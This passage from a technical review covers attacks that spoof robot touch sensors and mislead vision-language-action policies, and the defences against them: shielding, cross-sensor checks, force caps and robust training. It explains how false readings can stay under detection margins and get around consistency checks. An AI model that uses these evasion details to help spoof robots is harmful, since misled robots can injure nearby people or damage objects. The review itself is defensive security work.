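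| Touch sensor, GhostTac | A position near the robot, and an identical sensor to study beforehand |
| Touch sensor, PhantomTac | An object that the robot will handle, and an identical sensor to study beforehand |
| Touch sensor, Phantom Force | A position almost touching the sensor |

The three touch attacks need no password or network connection, so ordinary computer security doesn't stop them. A locked factory cell keeps most people away from the robot, but objects still enter the cell. In a hospital or shop, strangers can reach both the robot and the things it handles. GhostTac worked from up to 3 metres away and through a door or wall, although its effect weakened with distance and would probably weaken further if the robot moved quickly.

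Attackers have spoofed sensors outside research. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a civilian drone hijacked with a falsified satellite-navigation signal. The published evidence on touch sensors described here comes from laboratories. That reveals little about how often such attacks happen, because when a robot drops a bottle, there may be no sign of whether its sensor was faulty or spoofed.

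The number of papers about attacks doesn't show how often attacks happen either. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 58 records of attacks and found that research concentrates on perception and on the interfaces that carry out actions. They warn that such counts measure researchers' attention rather than real incidents.

### Shielding and signal checks

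Shielding blocks interference before it reaches the electronics. Wang and colleagues consider it effective in principle but often impractical and insufficient for touch sensors, which must stay thin, soft and exposed. They also propose better filters and circuits that cancel interference common to two signal lines. These add cost and complexity, and a defence against one kind of interference may not stop another. For example, PhantomTac caused false readings in magnetic sensors even though their correction for stray fields worked against ordinary electronic devices.

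Software can reject physically impossible readings. In one GhostTac test, a small sensor array registered a total load of 173 kilograms, which a sensible range check would catch. But an attacker can keep false readings within a normal range, so Wang and colleagues consider checks on size and smoothness unreliable. They suggest checking whether a real object could produce the pattern of pressure across the sensor, because GhostTac can't produce every pattern.

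### Comparing independent sensors

A stronger check compares the touch reading with another measurement of the same contact. Zhang and colleagues propose using the gripper's motor current, the joint torques and the gripper's speed. If the fingertip sensor shows a firm grip but the motor is under little load, the contact is probably false. If the sensor shows almost no contact while the motor is under heavy load and the gripper slows down, the robot is probably already squeezing something and should stop adding force. They present this as a potential defence and give no test results.

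The check depends on how accurately the second sensor measures force. In its simplest form, it raises an alarm when:

|touch reading − force estimated from the motor| > δ

The margin δ has to be larger than the normal disagreement between the sensor and the motor estimate, or the robot will stop constantly. But a false reading that differs from the motor estimate by less than δ goes unnoticed. If the target grip is 2 N, δ is 3 N and the motor estimate is accurate, a spoofed sensor could make the robot squeeze with up to 5 N before the alarm goes off. That may be harmless for a bottle but too much for a thin paper box.

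Joint torques would be a poor reference for such a light grip. PhantomTac's arm held its box with 1.3 to 2 N, but the Stanford cabinet robot couldn't use joint torques to reliably distinguish forces below about 3.3 N from noise. The forces from two opposing fingers also largely cancel before they reach the arm. The gripper's motor current is more promising, though friction in the gripper limits its accuracy too.

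Cameras can sometimes serve as the reference, but they help least where touch matters most, in contacts that the robot can't see.

The same idea works better for checking where a robot's arm is. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use joint readings to detect patterns that mislead a VLA's cameras. Their program calculates from the joint angles where the arm should appear in the image. It then examines the VLA's visual features to find where the network locates the arm, and measures the disagreement:

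D = √(Σ pₖ dₖ²)

Here pₖ is the share of the visual evidence for the arm found in image patch k, and dₖ is the distance from that patch to the arm's expected position. If all the evidence is in the right place, D is zero. If 10% of it is 20 patches away, D is about 6.3 patches. When D is too large, the program hides suspicious parts of the image from the network until D falls or the program reaches a limit on how much it may hide.

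On a real arm that had to put a toy duck in a bowl, OpenVLA succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts without an attack and 5 of 20 with one. With the defence, the program detected the attack in all 20 attempts and the robot succeeded in 16. In simulation, the success rate without an attack was about the same with the defence on or off. Attacks designed to avoid detection became less effective as they became harder to detect.

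The defence can miss an attack that changes how an object looks but leaves the network's view of the arm intact, such as one that makes a glass look like a bowl. It also depends on correct joint readings and camera calibration, so a faulty joint sensor may make a normal image look like an attack.

### Force limits that don't use the attacked sensor

A force cap limits the damage even when no one detects the false reading. An engineer can limit the current to a gripper's motor, so that a fingertip sensor stuck at zero can't make the gripper squeeze harder than the cap. Low stiffness limits an arm's force without any force reading, as long as the policy doesn't keep moving the arm's target position further into the obstacle.

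The force cap has to use a different sensor from the policy. In Lee's experiment, a separate layer stopped the policy that pressed too hard, but the layer and the policy both read force from the same wrist sensor. If that sensor had read 10 N too low, the layer would have allowed 10 N more than its limit. The failure analysis that safety standards require can show whether one false reading would disable both the policy and its protection.

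A fixed cap on grip force can't suit every object. A cap high enough to hold a full bottle may crush an empty paper cup, while a low one lets heavy things fall. In *FORTH*, a constant grip failed in both attempts when a disturbance required more force than it supplied, while every adaptive controller succeeded in both. The robot could choose a cap based on the object's appearance, but then a misleading camera image could raise the cap.

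An upper limit on force will not stop a robot from dropping a knife if a false reading makes it loosen its grip. The robot also needs a minimum grip force or a separate check that the knife is still in its hand.

### When a defence removes the sense it protects

Training a policy on corrupted inputs can make it less sensitive to errors. Lu and colleagues retrained their VLAs on data in which 30% of the examples contained simulated camera interference. They report that the success rate without interference fell by about 3% on average, although the rates they list imply a drop of about 1.4 percentage points.

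The gains were uneven. On one set of tasks, OpenVLA's success rose from 0% to 66.6% with moderately blurred images, but only from 0.6% to 3.4% with part of each image missing. The training and test data contained the same six types of interference, so the results don't show whether the gains extend to new types. The results also come only from simulation.

Watanabe and colleagues retrained SmolVLA on images with large random changes in colour and brightness, and the spotlight then hardly affected it in simulation. A less obvious drawback was that the policy had learned to ignore colour. On one set of tasks, it succeeded 90.5% of the time with grey images and 89.8% with colour ones, whereas the original policy's success rate fell from 89.4% to 10.0% without colour.

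This loss did not show up in the standard tasks because they rarely require a robot to tell objects of the same shape apart by colour. Watanabe and colleagues exposed it by having a real arm pick up either a red or a blue ball. They also trained a third version, ChromaGuard, on images that varied in brightness and strength of colour but not in hue.

| SmolVLA version | Success in normal light | Success under the spotlight |
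|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| Trained with all colours varied | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| ChromaGuard | 95.0% | 88.8% |

The version trained with all colours varied did about as well in normal light as a robot that picked a ball at random, and 90% of its failures involved the wrong colour. ChromaGuard avoided this problem because its training kept the information the task needed. The method was less useful with the larger model π0.5, which often confused the colours even before retraining. ChromaGuard succeeded 51.3% of the time in normal light, compared with 47.5% for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

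Force training could fail in the same way. If engineers randomly change the force readings without changing the demonstrated movements, a policy may learn to ignore force. Lee's policy with shuffled force values did this, and its imitation error didn't reveal it. Training with noise and drift of a realistic size should be less risky, as in *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity*, which used the error rates of its real finger. But a success rate on easy tasks wouldn't reveal that a policy ignores force, just as the standard tasks didn't reveal that a policy ignored colour, so the test has to include contacts that the robot can handle only by feeling them.

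### The more a policy obeys force, the more a false reading moves it

Making a policy respond to force lets it ease off when something is in the way, but it also means a false force reading can mislead it. In Lee's tests, a 12 N reading alone made the most responsive policy reverse its descent, and a spoofed sensor would have the same effect.

The noise tests by Parés-Morlans and colleagues show the same trade-off across three designs. The table gives each design's average success rate for inserting a plug, inserting a key and pressing a button, after training with real force readings or with random noise in their place.

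| Design | Real force readings | Noise instead of force |
|---|---|---|
| TA-VLA | 22% | 20% |
| ForceVLA | 29% | 24% |
| FACT | 64% | 21% |

Noise hurt FACT the most because FACT had gained the most from force. It still did about as well as the other two, so in this test relying more on force did not leave it worse off than a design that hardly used force. But each policy had trained with the noise and could learn to discount it. A sensor that gives good readings for months and then plausible false ones could do more harm, and none of these tests covered that case.

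When an arm is pressing on a surface, a force reading that is too high usually makes it stop or retreat, while one that is too low lets it press harder. A reasonable design can therefore let any force sensor reduce the pressure but require separate evidence before increasing it. This rule is less suitable for a grip, where loosening can drop the object, or for a humanoid leaning on something to keep its balance.

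### When a second sensor helps

Whether another sensor adds protection depends on how the robot combines the readings. Suppose that each of two contact sensors misses 1% of real contacts and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of checks, and that their errors are independent:

| Rule for stopping | Missed contacts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Stop if either sensor reports contact | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 500 |
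| Stop only if both report contact | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

If either sensor can stop the robot, an attacker must fool both to hide a contact but only one to force a stop. If both must agree before the robot stops, fooling one is enough to hide a contact. The first rule makes more sense near people, since a needless stop is usually less harmful than a missed collision. It also lets the robot respond to light touches that only the skin detects. Requiring agreement makes more sense before the robot tightens its grip or lifts a fragile object.

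These figures hold only if the sensors fail independently. Two identical fingertip pads may wear out at different times, but the same interference can affect both at once. GhostTac altered readings from both resistive and capacitive sensors, so two sensors of different types may also fail together. PhantomTac doesn't directly affect purely optical, resistive or capacitive sensors, so any of these covering the same contact could expose a false magnetic reading.

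A second sensor can't check the first if it measures something else. For example, a camera that sees the top of a cup can't confirm the force on the cup's hidden side. If a learned policy receives both readings but has no rule for what to do when they conflict, the second sensor may only add another source of false readings.

Ordinary errors can mislead a robot in the same way. When Cui and colleagues added fingertip readings to their camera-based policy, it succeeded less often, possibly because it treated stray touches on the way to the object as the start of a grip.
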